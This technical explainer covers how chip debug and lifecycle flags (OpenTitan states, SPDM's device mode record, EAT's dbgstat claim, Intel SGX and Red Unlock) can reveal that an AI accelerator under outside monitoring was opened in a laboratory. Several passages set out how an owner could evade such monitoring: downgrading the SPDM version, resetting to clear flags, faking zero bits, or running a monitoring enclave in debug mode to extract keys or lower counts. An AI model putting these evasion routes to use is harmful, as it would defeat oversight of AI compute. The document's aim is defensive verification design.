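# Debug and lifecycle flags as evidence that a chip has been opened in a laboratory

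## How chips are debugged, locked and made to report their state

Debug and lifecycle flags are values inside a chip that show whether its engineering interfaces are open and what stage of its life it has reached. Engineers need deep access to a chip while they design, test and repair it, and manufacturers close most of that access before the chip goes on sale. Many chips can include the flags in an attestation report, which is a statement, signed by the chip, of its identity, firmware and configuration. A remote party, called the verifier, checks the report against the values it expects.

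A verifier usually wants to know whether an outsider has tampered with someone's machine. This is harder to establish when the suspect is the owner. Suppose a company or government holds AI accelerators, the processors that train and run large AI models, on the condition that an outside body may monitor how it uses them. If the owner opens one in a laboratory, the chip's next report may or may not reveal it, depending on how the manufacturer locked the chip and which part of the chip produces the report.

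### What a debug port and a test mode reach

A debug port is a hardware interface through which an engineer can halt a chip and read or change its internal state. The most common kind is JTAG, a serial interface named after the industry group that devised it. *Cultivating Security*, by Vafaei, Saha and colleagues, describes what the port offers on RISC-V, an open processor design. The engineer can stop and resume each processor core, run chosen instructions on a halted core, and read or write memory directly over the chip's internal bus, which can bypass the memory protection that applies to ordinary software. Debugging can start at the first instruction after a reset. All of this counts as invasive debug, as opposed to debugging that only observes.

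MITRE's *On-Chip Debug and Test Interface With Improper Access Control*, an entry in a public catalogue of hardware and software weaknesses, warns that almost all the information in a device may be accessible through a debug port. Its example is a home router protected by a login prompt. Someone with access to an open debug port can stop the router before its operating system starts and copy all its firmware without logging in.

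A test mode exposes a chip's internal circuits so that the manufacturer can find defects. It usually does this through scan chains, which link the chip's flip-flops, the one-bit memory cells that hold its working state, end to end. A tester can then shift known values in at one end and read the results at the other. *High-Level Approaches to Hardware Security* (2022) describes the typical wiring as five JTAG pins, for a clock, a mode switch, a reset, data in and data out. Encryption circuits also hold their working values in flip-flops, so scan chains can expose those values, and researchers have demonstrated scan-chain attacks on two standard ciphers, DES and AES.

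The two kinds of access overlap, but a chip can switch them separately. OpenTitan, an open-source design for a security chip, has separate switches in its *Device Life Cycle* for factory test functions, processor debugging, and back doors into the chip's permanent memory that bypass the normal protections. A flag that covered only processor debugging would not show whether the other two were enabled.

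Manufacturers accept the danger because they cannot build chips without the access. ASSET InterTech, which sells test tools, lists the uses in order: checking the first silicon, testing the first circuit boards for faults, loading software onto them and finding out why they malfunction. *Digital Twin for Secure Semiconductor Lifecycle Management* (2022) includes JTAG and built-in self-tests among the sources of data on chips in the field. Repair staff and firmware developers also want access after the sale, each to a different depth.

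### How manufacturers close the access

The cheapest way to lock a debug port is to leave its pins unconnected or bury them in the inner layers of the circuit board. MITRE treats this as a workaround for missing authorisation inside the chip. Anyone who reaches the pins gets access, so the method offers little protection against a laboratory.

A stronger protection is a fuse, a one-time-programmable bit that fixes part of a chip's configuration, such as whether debugging is allowed. Chip suppliers commonly blow a fuse during manufacture to disable JTAG, but then they can't use the port either. Digi, which makes embedded computer modules, warns that disabling JTAG completely could affect its procedure for returned products. It also offers an intermediate setting that opens the port only to someone who can answer a challenge with a secret key.

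A blown fuse does not always disable debugging on the whole chip. Microchip's *Physical Restrictions for JTAG Debug Mode* describes a fuse that permanently prevents debugging of the protected part of a processor but leaves the ordinary part open. That may be enough for a chip whose secrets are all in the protected part. It would be a poor arrangement for monitoring an accelerator if the firmware that counts the accelerator's work ran in the ordinary part.

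Many manufacturers therefore ship chips with the debug port closed and allow a debug unlock, which opens it later. The engineer presents a debug token, a message signed by the vendor that authorises the unlock, usually for one named chip. Texas Instruments' *Secure Debug User Guide* describes a certificate that carries the unique number of the chip it opens, though some board configurations permit a wildcard that skips the match. In the scheme of Vafaei and colleagues, the certificate also sets the level of access, and the issuing authority keeps a table of the certificates it has signed. A token can therefore leave a record outside the chip, in the issuer's files, but a laboratory that got in without a token would leave no record there.

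### From blank silicon to scrap

One-time-programmable memory can also record which stage of its life a chip is in. This lifecycle state determines which of the chip's interfaces work. OpenTitan publishes its full sequence of lifecycle states.

| Stage | OpenTitan's name | Processor debugging | Factory test functions | Where the chip can go next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank silicon | RAW | closed | closed | factory test, scrap |
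| Factory test | TEST_UNLOCKED | open | open | locked for transport, development, production, repair, scrap |
| Locked for transport | TEST_LOCKED | closed | closed | factory test, development, production, scrap |
| Development | DEV | open | closed | repair, scrap |
| Production | PROD | closed | closed | repair, scrap |
| Production without repair | PROD_END | closed | closed | scrap |
| Return for repair | RMA | open | open | scrap |
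| Scrap | SCRAP | closed | closed | nowhere |

A chip cannot return to an earlier one of these states. Factory test is the only stage when the maker can lock a chip for transport and unlock it again on arrival, and each change moves the chip to a new numbered state that it cannot reuse. If the stored values match no legal state, the chip enters an invalid state with every function off, which OpenTitan's designers intend as a catch-all for corruption, failures and active attacks.

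Moving an OpenTitan chip from production to repair reopens everything that was locked, so the design restricts this step. Whoever requests it must supply a token unique to the chip, and hardware erases the owner's stored content before the change takes effect. The chip can never go back to production afterwards, so a "return for repair" is in practice a return for diagnosis.

PSA Certified (2023), a security certification scheme for connected devices, describes a more generic lifecycle: assembly and test, provisioning with the production secrets, a secured state in which the device spends most of its life, debugging, and decommissioning. Unlike OpenTitan's lifecycle, this one lets a device return from debugging to the secured state if it can withhold its production secrets for the whole session and be fully trustworthy again on exit. The scheme calls this recoverable debugging. Any other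 device must make its secrets permanently inaccessible as debugging begins, and can then only be decommissioned. Decommissioning is final unless a full factory reset makes the device indistinguishable from a new one, with new secrets, in which case it is a different device for a verifier's purposes.

The word "production" in a report is therefore stronger evidence about the past of some chips than of others. An OpenTitan chip in that state has never been through the repair state, but a device with recoverable debugging may have been in a debug state an hour earlier.

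### How a chip reports on itself

The root of trust is the part of a chip that starts first, holds the chip's secrets and signs its reports. It has to be at a lower level than everything those reports describe. In *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's description of remote attestation, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues use the term for components that generate no evidence about themselves, so the manufacturer has to vouch for them.

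The process begins at reset. The root of trust takes a measurement, a cryptographic hash, of the first firmware that will run. It can add the hardware's state and configuration to the measurement, and this is one place where debug and lifecycle flags can enter. It then combines the result with the device secret, a unique value inside the chip from which the other keys derive. Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) gives the following as one acceptable way to do so:

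CDI = HMAC(UDS, H(FMC))

Here UDS is the unique device secret, FMC (first measured code) is that first piece of firmware, H is a hash function and HMAC is a hash that also takes a secret key. The output, the compound device identifier (CDI), is a new secret that can't feasibly be used to recover the device secret. Before the firmware starts, the root of trust blocks access to the device secret and erases what remains of it in memory, so the firmware receives only the CDI. Changing even one bit of the firmware changes the CDI, so altered firmware never receives the genuine version's secret.

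Later stages repeat the step. Android Open Source Project's *Device Identifier Composition Engine* describes a version in which each stage uses its secret to derive the next stage's secret. Each stage also signs a certificate for the next stage that includes that next stage's measurement and the mode in which the device booted. The attestation key, which is the private key that signs reports, comes from this chain.

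Next the verifier requests a report and sends a nonce, an unpredictable number chosen for this request. The chip signs its measurements together with the nonce, so an old report cannot be passed off as new. DMTF's *SPDM Specification*, an industry standard for this exchange, reserves part of the reply for the device's debug mode. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Measurements* lists the status of debug tokens among the values that one of the company's network cards reports. The verifier traces the signature back to the manufacturer's certificate, checks the nonce, and compares each measurement with its reference value, the published value it should match. It then applies a policy, which might require the lifecycle state to be production and debugging to be off.

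A nonce shows that a signature is recent, but Birkholz and colleagues point out that the chip may have gathered the signed values long before. If a chip recorded its debug status at boot and somebody opened the port afterwards, a newly signed report would still show the port as closed. PSA Certified prevents this by requiring a device to reset when it changes its security state, if it can attest in either the old state or the new one. The Trusted Computing Group's rules are looser. They let software that runs after the root of trust open the debug port mid-session, but any attempt to read the device secret must then fail or return an unrelated value.

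### The laboratory and the verifier

The laboratory in the monitoring case has money, time, specialist instruments and probably more than one accelerator, so it can risk ruining a few. It controls the power supply, the host computer and the network connection, so it can leave a chip switched off for months or reset it at any time. It might want to run altered firmware that undercounts the chip's work, or to extract the attestation key so that it can sign anything. The verifier never handles the chip and has only the reports, the manufacturer's certificates and the reference values.

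Work in this field has already considered hostile owners. Birkholz and colleagues describe a manufacturer that releases a machine learning model only to devices that pass attestation, to hide the model's details from attackers who may include the customer. They also observe that physical possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible, so a verifier may trust devices on its own premises and distrust those that others own. In monitoring, the verifier cannot limit its trust this way, because the accelerators are on the other side's premises from the start.

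For the laboratory's work to leave a trace that the verifier could see, three conditions have to hold at once:

1. The root of trust observes the route that the laboratory used.
2. The record survives until the next report.
3. The chip reports again, with a key that the laboratory can neither use nor copy.

A chip can most easily detect that a laboratory is opening it when the laboratory presents a debug token. The chip has to check the token before it opens the port, and the root of trust can set a flag during the check. A fault that makes the chip skip the check, or a probe on its internal wiring, may not trigger any of that logic. Access through the official port can also go undetected. OpenTitan does not support temporary debug unlocks on production chips, partly because an outsider could then hijack the device "without the processor being aware". Measuring the firmware at boot does not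 solve this problem, because the hash stays the same if somebody later alters the firmware in memory.

Whether a flag survives depends mostly on where the chip stores it. A flag in an ordinary register is lost when the power goes off, and the laboratory controls the power. To clear secrets, PSA Certified requires resets on the way into and out of debugging, but these would also clear such a flag. Its generic lifecycle does not require a lasting record of a recoverable debug session. That is tolerable if the design works as intended, because such a session exposes no production secrets. The lack of a record matters when the design has a flaw, which is when a verifier would most want the record.

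The condition about the key looks to me-

asures against physical attack as much as to cryptography. Birkholz and colleagues state the requirement: in many cases the owner of a device must not be able to modify the part that attests or extract keys from it, because forged evidence would follow. The formula for the CDI shows how complete the loss would be. Anyone with a copy of the genuine firmware can compute its hash. Add the device secret, and the CDI follows, then the later keys that derive from it, and an ordinary computer can sign a report with every flag in its proper position while the accelerator lies in pieces on the bench. A leak further down the chain can be enough, and the Trusted Computing Group warns of impersonation if a CDI gets out. A laboratory that cannot read the key might still misuse it, by getting the chip to sign false values.

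Signing keys vary widely in how hard they are to steal, and a valid signature does not show how well the key was protected. Protection ranges from little more than isolation by the operating system to specialised hardware that resists attacks that open the package, induce faults or measure power use. PSA Certified leaves the extent of tamper resistance to each product's threat analysis.

A chip may also stop reporting. PSA Certified requires this while someone is debugging the root of trust, when the device must not sign anything with its attestation key. The verifier then cannot distinguish a chip being debugged from one that has a failed power supply or is in storage. If the owner must submit a report every day, a missing one is a reason to ask questions, but the verifier cannot tell from it what happened.

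### Open now, open since the last reset, ever open

Debug flags with similar names can cover very different periods. The simplest kind reports only whether the debug port is open when the chip checks it, so a laboratory can evade it by closing the port before the next report. In *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, an internet standard for the contents of such reports, Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues state that the plain "disabled" value does not rule out earlier debugging.

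A flag can instead cover the whole period since the last reset. The hardware sets a bit when debugging opens and holds it until the chip restarts, even if the port closes first. A laboratory can still clear the bit by restarting the chip, and the restart itself is weak evidence of debugging because servers restart for many ordinary reasons.

To show that debugging was ever open, a chip needs a permanent debug record, a flag that stays set after a reset. The chip must store this flag in a fuse or other memory that keeps its contents without power, and must write it before granting debug access. OpenTitan's repair state is in effect such a record, because a chip enters it by programming one-time memory (and its keys change at the same moment). A legitimate repair of an honest owner's chip also sets the flag, so the verifier needs the manufacturer's repair records to distinguish it from an illicit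 unlock. A permanent debug record is easy to confuse with a fuse that permanently disables debugging. Such a fuse prevents later use of the port it controls, but does not show whether anyone used that port before the fuse blew.

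## What the SPDM and EAT standards let a device say about debugging

The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) includes a standard record for debug status. Some of its bits show whether debugging is open now, and others show whether it was open since the last reset. One bit permanently records whether invasive debugging was ever open after manufacture, and a laboratory would have most reason to fear that bit. DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025) gives the format in version 1.4.0. DMTF, an association of computer companies, added the record in version 1.2.0, in November 2021, so a device that follows only the 2019 or 2020 version has no standard way to send the record.

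### How the record reaches a verifier

An SPDM exchange has a requester, often the host computer, and a responder, which might be a network card or an accelerator. They first agree on a protocol version, a set of capabilities and the cryptographic algorithms. The requester can then ask for the responder's measurements, all at once or one at a time by index number. To get a signature, the requester must ask for one and send a 32-byte nonce. The responder then signs a log that covers the opening negotiation and the measurement messages. Any other kind of message between the measurement messages restarts the log, and the signature does not cover measurements from before the restart. A verifier therefore has to check that the debug record is in the signed log.

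Index numbers 1 to 239 have no fixed meaning. A vendor can report debug information at any of them, as NVIDIA does with the status of its debug tokens, but a verifier then needs the vendor's documents to interpret it. DMTF reserves 240 to 254 for fixed purposes and has assigned two of them. Index 253 is for a manifest that describes the device's other measurements, and index 254 (0xFE) is for the device mode record.

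The record is 16 bytes long and follows seven bytes that give its index, format, type and length. Its type is 0x05, which devices must send as raw data, although they may send most other measurements as hashes. A verifier can therefore read each bit without knowing the whole value in advance.

### The four fields

The 16 bytes divide into four fields of four bytes each:

- OperationalModeCapabilities: which operational modes the device can report
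- OperationalModeState: which of those modes it is in
- DeviceModeCapabilities: which kinds of debug status the device can report
- DeviceModeState: the debug status itself

A zero in a state field means "no" only if the matching bit in the capabilities field is 1. If the capability bit is also zero, the device does not report on that point. A verifier therefore needs to read both fields to distinguish a "no" from a missing report.

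The six operational modes are manufacturing, validation, normal operation, recovery, return for repair (RMA) and decommissioned. They occupy bits 0 to 5 in that order, so an OperationalModeState of 0x04 means normal operation. These bits show only the current mode. DMTF's glossary does not define the modes, and the record has no rules about the order in which a device may enter them. A device in normal operation may have come back from repair, unless its manufacturer's design rules that out, as OpenTitan's does.

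DMTF distinguishes two debug modes. Invasive debug mode might expose, or allow changes to, firmware, hardware or settings that can access the device's security keys, states and contexts. Non-invasive debug mode gives no such access to anything critical to security. This differs slightly from the common use of the words, since a debugger that only read out a key would count as invasive. The manufacturer has to decide which debug features belong in each group, and the record does not show how it decided.

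The table lists the five debug bits and decodes them for two example devices. Device A reports DeviceModeCapabilities of 0x1A and DeviceModeState of 0x10. Device B reports 0x0A and 0x00.

| Bit | Meaning when it is 1 | Device A | Device B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Non-invasive debugging is active | not reported | not reported |
| 1 | Invasive debugging is active | no | no |
| 2 | Non-invasive debugging has been active in this reset cycle | not reported | not reported |
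| 3 | Invasive debugging has been active in this reset cycle | no | no |
| 4 | Invasive debugging has been active at least once since the device left manufacturing mode | yes | not reported |

In binary, 0x1A is 11010, so device A can report bits 1, 3 and 4. Its state, 0x10, is 10000, so only bit 4 is set. This means invasive debugging is closed now and has not been open since the last reset, but somebody opened it at least once after the device left manufacturing mode. The record does not show who opened it, when, how often or why.

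Device B's capabilities, 0x0A, are 01010 in binary, so it reports only bits 1 and 3. Both bits are zero in its state, which rules out invasive debugging now and earlier in this reset cycle, but not in previous cycles. After a debug session and a restart, the device would report the same values as an untouched one. To rule out invasive debugging since manufacture, a device would have to report capabilities of 0x1A and a state of 0x00.

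The capabilities field needs its own reference value. If altered firmware on device A stopped reporting bit 4, the device would send 0x0A and 0x00, like device B, and a policy that checked only for disallowed 1s would accept it. The verifier can detect this by comparing the capabilities field with 0x1A, the value that every genuine device of that model reports.

### A device may leave the record out

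A device can conform to SPDM without providing any debug information. The only responses DMTF requires of every device are those for the protocol version, capabilities, algorithms and errors. Measurements are optional, and a device that provides them may be unable to sign them. Even a device that signs its measurements may have nothing at index 254, in which case it returns an error if asked for that index. The manufacturer can also include a record there but leave every debug capability bit at zero.

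The record can also be lost if the two endpoints negotiate an older protocol version, because they must then use only what that version defines. The host computer in the monitoring case belongs to the laboratory, so it could negotiate version 1.1, which lacks the record, with an accelerator that supports 1.4. Every SPDM message starts with its version number, so a verifier that receives the signed log can see which version was used. The verifier must still have a policy of rejecting the older version and know in advance that the accelerator supports a newer one.

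### How far a verifier can trust bit 4

DMTF defines what bit 4 indicates, but does not require a device to store the bit in a particular kind of memory, protect it from firmware that tries to clear it, or write it before debugging opens. A fuse and a flash chip would both keep the bit through a loss of power, but a laboratory can't easily restore a blown fuse. With ordinary flash memory, the laboratory might copy the contents before unlocking the chip and write them back afterwards. Both designs would report the same capability, 0x1A, so the verifier must learn from the manufacturer which one the device uses.

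The starting point is also imprecise, because bit 4 covers debugging after the device leaves manufacturing mode, which DMTF does not define. Debugging in the factory should not count, or every chip would have the bit set. But the definition leaves open what happens if a device can return to manufacturing mode, which a careful manufacturer would make impossible.

Another difficulty is that the device reports on its own debugging. DMTF advises against trusting a device in invasive debug mode, and that advice covers everything the device signs, including the debug record. If the debugger can reach the memory where firmware assembles the record, a laboratory can change a 1 to a 0 before the device signs it. A 1 is therefore much better evidence than a 0, because the laboratory has no reason to fake a 1. Bit 4 can help if it is stored in a fuse and the laboratory later returns the chip to service,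 because genuine firmware running with no debugger attached will read the fuse and report the 1. This assumes the laboratory has not extracted the attestation key.

Bits 1 and 3 can fail to show a debug session even when the firmware is unaltered. Some devices cannot take new measurements on request, so a requester that wants current values has to reset the device first. Without a reset, the values may date from the device's last start, before anyone opened the debug port. A reset would refresh them, but it would also begin a new reset cycle, and bits 0 to 3 describe only the present moment and the current cycle. On these devices, only bit 4 in the record could reveal a debug session that began after the device started and ended with a reset. Devices declare during the opening negotiation whether they can provide fresh measurements, so a verifier can find out which kind it has.

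### The EAT debug claim

The Entity Attestation Token (EAT), which became RFC 9711 in April 2025, standardises the contents of a report but not how the report travels. Each statement in a token is a claim, and the claim for debug status has the name dbgstat. It covers JTAG and other diagnostic hardware built into a chip, and also privileged software that can inspect or change memory across the whole system. Lundblade and colleagues define five values:

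| Value | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | enabled | At least one debug facility is open now, even if it is only the manufacturer's hardware diagnostics |
| 1 | disabled | All debug facilities are closed now; they may have been open before and may open again |
| 2 | disabled-since-boot | All are closed now and have been since the device started |
| 3 | disabled-permanently | As value 2, and only the manufacturer can open any of them again |
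| 4 | disabled-fully-and-permanently | All are closed for good, to the manufacturer as well |

Each value from 2 upwards includes the conditions of the values below it. Values 2, 3 and 4 therefore cover the past, but only back to the last start. No value corresponds to SPDM's bit 4. If device A from the earlier example also had its non-invasive debugging closed, it could truthfully report disabled-since-boot, and so could a chip that nobody had ever opened.

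The name of value 3, disabled-permanently, is misleading for monitoring. Debugging is permanently disabled for users and developers, but the manufacturer can still open the port. A debug token signed by the manufacturer arguably falls within that exception, whoever presents it. A laboratory with such a token could unlock the chip, work on it and restart it, and the chip could then correctly report disabled-permanently again. Value 4 means that the chip can no longer be unlocked through its debug facilities, but as with any permanent closure, it may have been debugged before.

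SPDM's record has no bit to show whether anyone could open debugging later, whereas values 3 and 4 of EAT's dbgstat claim narrow or remove that possibility. EAT is also stricter about the present, since any open debug facility forces the value to "enabled". If an engineer traced a program's timing without touching any secret, the SPDM record would have bit 0 set and bit 1 at zero, so a verifier could choose to tolerate the tracing. In EAT, the same tracing would turn dbgstat to "enabled", and the verifier could not distinguish it from a debugger with full control. However, the EAT definition expressly includes the manufacturer's own hardware diagnostics, so a manufacturer would find it harder to argue that a factory test mode does not count.

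A verifier that receives frequent reports can partly make up for dbgstat's short memory. EAT has a separate claim, bootcount, for the number of times a device has started. Suppose an accelerator reports disabled-since-boot on Monday and again on Friday:

- If the boot count is 41 both times, debugging was closed for the whole interval, because Friday's statement reaches back to a start that came before Monday's report.
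- If Friday's count is 42, the port may have been open between Monday's report and the restart.
- If Friday's count is 43, the chip also went through a complete session without reporting, and debugging may have been open for all of it.

The method depends on a count that the laboratory cannot set back, but Lundblade and colleagues require only that the device have persistent storage for it. Ordinary restarts also create gaps in the record, but a chip that normally restarts once a month and suddenly shows six restarts in a week is worth investigating. The same reasoning applies to bit 3 of the SPDM record, but that record contains no count of resets, so the verifier would have to get one from elsewhere.

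An accelerator board may hold several processors, each with its own debug facilities. An EAT can describe them as submodules, each with its own claims inside the larger token. Submodules do not inherit the device's overall debug status. If the token reports debugging closed for the board, for example, a verifier must not assume that it is also closed in a memory controller. Even when one debug port serves an entire chip, every submodule has to report that port's status separately.

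### What the profiles require

EAT makes no claim mandatory, so a token can leave out dbgstat and not report debug status. Binding rules come from profiles, which fix the contents of tokens for a particular use. The *OCP Profile for IETF Entity Attestation Token* covers chips, hard drives and accelerators. It comes from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes shared designs for data-centre hardware. The profile makes four claims mandatory: the nonce, dbgstat, the name of the profile, and the measurements. This closes the largest gap in EAT for a monitor, since a device that follows the profile cannot omit its debug status. The device can still report plain "disabled", which means only that debugging is off at present.

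This profile makes the boot count optional, along with the time since the last start and a value that distinguishes one session from the next. The Open Compute Project considers these supplementary and the four mandatory claims enough to establish a device's security posture. That is reasonable for a cloud customer checking whether a machine is safe to use today, but a monitor who wants to know what happened to it last month should insist on the boot count. The manufacturer's identifier is also optional, except that a device reporting value 3 must include it, because EAT requires the token to identify the one party that can still open the port.

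The measurements may reveal more about the past than dbgstat does. The profile recommends that devices describe their hardware configuration, including fuse settings and the lifecycle state. Devices can report a hash of the security fuses and may add the raw values. If a debug unlock blew one of those fuses, the hash would no longer match its reference value, revealing the change, but the verifier would need the raw values to identify the fuse. A manufacturer could report a permanent debug record explicitly in one of the five private claims that the profile allows. Lundblade and colleagues did not make dbgstat extensible, but they suggest that a vendor that needs more detail report its own claim alongside it. Arm has a separate claim for the lifecycle state, and NVIDIA uses dbgstat itself.

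These values are easy to confuse. The profile's own example gives dbgstat as 2 and labels it "disabled", but in the EAT standard 1 means "disabled" and 2 means "disabled-since-boot". A developer who followed the label might build a chip that checks only whether debugging is disabled now but reports that it has been disabled since boot. The verifier would then wrongly assume that the chip had tracked its debug state since boot.

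### The debug flag in DICE certificates

Debug status can also appear in the certificate for the attestation key. The Open Compute Project's profile permits that certificate to include TCBInfo, an optional extension from the Trusted Computing Group's specifications for DICE, the chain of keys derived from the device secret. (TCB stands for trusted computing base, the parts of a system on which its security depends.) One of the extension's operational flags is for debug mode. The flag applies to the part of the device that the certificate describes, such as one stage of firmware, so it may not reflect the state of every debug port on the chip.

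The flag also reflects only the device's state when it issued the certificate. DMTF notes that a device can create certificates of this kind for itself, and that they may change when it resets. If somebody opens a port after startup, the flag will not show it, and the certificate from the next start need not show it either, so the certificate does not add a permanent debug record. A verifier can still use it to check the report, since a debug flag in the certificate and "disabled-since-boot" in the report would be a contradiction to investigate.

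### The draft profile for GPUs

*An EAT Profile for Trustworthy Device Assignment* (Poirier, Birkholz and Fossati, 2026), which is still in preparation, deals with GPUs more directly. It describes a token for devices that a host computer assigns to a protected virtual machine, whose memory the host cannot read. The virtual machine needs evidence of a GPU's identity, firmware and configuration before sending data to it. The token has an entry for each assigned device, built from the SPDM messages that the device sent.

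The claims in revision 10, from June 2026, do not include dbgstat. An entry for an SPDM device must contain its measurements, its certificates or both, so an entry with only certificates is valid and need not include any debug status. Poirier and colleagues state that the format adds no security constraints to SPDM's own, and they leave it to others to choose and enforce such constraints. For older devices that cannot attest, the readable form of an entry requires only the vendor and device identification codes.

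SPDM's device mode record could fill the gap, but revision 10 is inconsistent about it. It lists device mode as a permitted measurement type but allows only index numbers 1 to 239, and DMTF has fixed the device mode record at 254. Read literally, the format has no place for the record. The record may still be available in the signed log, which an entry includes whenever it includes the GPU's signature over its measurements, so that an outside party can check the signature. The log will contain the record if the GPU supports it and the virtual machine asked for all the GPU's measurements, but a verifier would have to extract it.

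The draft is still changing. Smith (2026), in *Call for adoption*, gave the Internet Engineering Task Force working group until 11 September to decide whether to adopt it. The group adopted it, and a draft under the group's name has replaced the one by Poirier and colleagues. Extending the permitted index numbers to 254 would remove the inconsistency. For a monitor of AI accelerators, it would be more important to make the device mode record mandatory, with bit 4 among its capabilities.

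## Intel SGX: the enclave debug attribute and the Red Unlock state

On Intel processors, "debugging" can mean two unrelated things. A programmer can debug one protected program with instructions the processor provides, and an engineer can debug the processor itself after unlocking its hardware. Intel's attestation reports include a plain flag for a program in debug mode. The reports are much less clear about the state of the hardware, which is what a laboratory would open. These are general-purpose processors, but they are relevant here because similar chips act as hosts for AI accelerators and researchers have publicly studied their debug hardware for years.

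### Debugging an enclave

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) let a program keep some of its code and data in an enclave, a region of memory that other software on the machine, including the operating system, cannot read. The processor measures the enclave as it loads, and the machine can then produce an attestation report about it, which Intel calls a quote.

The chapter *Enclave Code Debug and Profiling* in Intel's processor manual divides enclaves into production and debug enclaves. They differ in one bit, DEBUG, in the enclave's attributes. If DEBUG is 1, software outside the enclave can read its memory with the EDBGRD instruction and change it with EDBGWR. If DEBUG is 0, the processor blocks both.

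A debugger's access to a debug enclave is close to complete. According to its reference entry, *EDBGRD*, the instruction copies eight bytes at a time on a 64-bit system and ignores the page's read, write and execute permissions. Only the kernel, or something equally privileged, can run it, but this is no obstacle in the monitoring case because the kernel belongs to the machine's owner. A debugger can also switch on breakpoints, tracing and performance monitoring inside a debug enclave. It does this by writing to the enclave's memory with EDBGWR, so it cannot do the same to a production enclave.

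Intel leaves the DEBUG bit out of the enclave's measurement, so developers can debug the exact program they intend to release without signing a second version. The bit appears among the attributes in the quote and is also used to derive the enclave's keys. An enclave that saved a secret under one of these keys during a production run cannot recover it in debug mode, because the processor derives a different key. Intel warns that a debug enclave may need substitute data to do anything meaningful.

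A verifier that checks the measurement but not the DEBUG attribute can therefore trust an enclave that the host can read and change. Suppose the owner of a data centre has agreed to run a monitoring program in an enclave on each host. The program counts the training work that passes through the host and signs the totals with a key, which the verifier sends once attestation succeeds. The owner starts the genuine program with DEBUG set to 1. The quote has a valid signature, the right nonce and the right measurement, so the verifier sends the key. The owner's kernel can then copy the key out of the enclave or lower the count before each signature.

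The change in the derived keys protects secrets that the enclave saved during an earlier production run, but not a secret that the verifier has just delivered to the debug enclave. The verifier can prevent this exposure by rejecting any quote in which DEBUG is 1.

### The same flag in TDX, SEV-SNP and Nitro

Newer systems that protect a whole virtual machine have similar flags. In Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), the attestation report includes the debug attribute of the virtual machine, which Intel calls a trust domain. In AMD SEV-SNP, the policy that governs each virtual machine from launch has a debug bit, and the attestation report includes that policy. AWS Nitro Enclaves reports all-zero measurements for an enclave that starts in debug mode. Amazon's design is the safest of the three for a careless verifier, because checking the measurement alone is enough to reject a debug enclave.

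*Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) Security Review* (Aktas, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed public account of the TDX debug attribute. For the review, Google engineers spent nine months examining the first version of TDX with Intel's cooperation. When the attribute is set, the host can read and write all of a trust domain's memory and much of its internal state, so the reviewers advise owners not to trust a domain in this state. The attribute cannot change during a trust domain's life, so a report that shows it off also shows that it has been off since the domain started, much as "disabled-since-boot" does for a device in an EAT.

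That guarantee depends on the memory where the processor keeps the attribute. Aktas and colleagues found no way to reach the debug functions of a trust domain that had the attribute off, but they called the bit an attractive target for memory corruption. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, later switched it on without changing the victim's attestation status.

These flags all describe one piece of running software. Whoever starts an enclave chooses its DEBUG value, so a locked chip fresh from the factory can run debug enclaves alongside production ones, and a value of 1 is not evidence that a laboratory has opened the chip. A value of 0 means that the processor blocks EDBGRD and EDBGWR for that enclave, but somebody could still have halted the processor through a hardware port, which does not depend on those instructions. A service that translated DEBUG = 0 into "disabled"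 in an EAT would overstate its evidence, since the EAT debug claim also covers JTAG and the manufacturer's own diagnostics.

### Intel's hardware debug states

The state of the hardware is separate from the enclave's debug attribute, and Intel has several names for it. In a white paper on a flaw in its debug system, Intel (2020) describes a chip as a set of hardware blocks joined by an internal network. One block sets the debug policy for the whole chip and signals any change to the others. Each of the others must erase its secrets before it opens its debug interface.

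The white paper concentrates on the management engine, a small separate processor that Intel builds into its chips and chipsets to run security functions. The policy has four main levels:

| State | Who must authorise it | Management engine's production keys | Management engine's debug interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green: normal operation | nobody | available | closed |
| Orange: the system manufacturer can debug the blocks it customises | system manufacturer | unavailable | closed, but open on Apollo Lake and Gemini Lake chips |
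| Red: Intel can debug any block | Intel | unavailable | open |
| Delayed Authentication Mode (DAM): the chip is ready for debugging | nobody | unavailable | closed |

Red Unlock commonly means putting a chip into the Red state, the deepest of the four. An engineer is supposed to do this with a debug token that Intel has signed for that one chip. The management engine's firmware finds the token in the machine's flash memory, verifies it and then sends a request to change the policy.

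When the policy changes, the fuse controller stops supplying the management engine's production keys. The engine gets a separate debugging key instead, and its other keys change as a result. Intel did this so that even its own authorised staff would not see the production secrets, but the change also lets remote parties detect that a chip has been unlocked. The management engine can act as a TPM, a standard security component that identifies a computer and protects its keys. On an unlocked chip, this TPM has to identify itself with a debug key. A film company that streams protected video can likewise detect that the firmware is using test keys.

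In the flaw described in the white paper, the management engine derived some of its most important replacement keys in DAM from a value of all zeros. These keys were therefore identical in every system of the same chip generation, and an attacker who learned them on one system could use them on all the others. Entering DAM did not require a signed token. The production keys remained inaccessible throughout, and Intel fixed the flaw by deriving the replacement keys from the debugging key, which is different in every chip. A design that withholds production keys during debugging must also ensure that an attacker cannot predict their replacements.

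Intel lists SGX among the technologies that this flaw did not affect. The white paper describes which of the management engine's keys become unavailable, but it does not cover SGX's separate root keys.

### The SGX root keys

Each processor with SGX holds two secret values in its fuses. The root provisioning key is the basis for remote attestation, and the root sealing key for encrypting data that an enclave stores outside itself. Intel keeps a copy of each provisioning key in a protected data centre but none of the sealing keys, according to heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX*. The processor derives another key from these secrets, and Intel signs a certificate for it that lets a verifier trace a quote to a genuine Intel processor.

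On 26 August 2024 Mark Ermolov, a researcher at the Russian security company Positive Technologies, announced on Twitter that he had extracted the root provisioning key from an Intel processor, and that the root sealing key was "also compromised". According to heise online, the processor was a low-cost Celeron that Intel had discontinued several years earlier. Ermolov had spent about seven years investigating the protected parts of Intel chips, and he had put this one into the debug mode that Intel normally reserves for hardware developers under contract.

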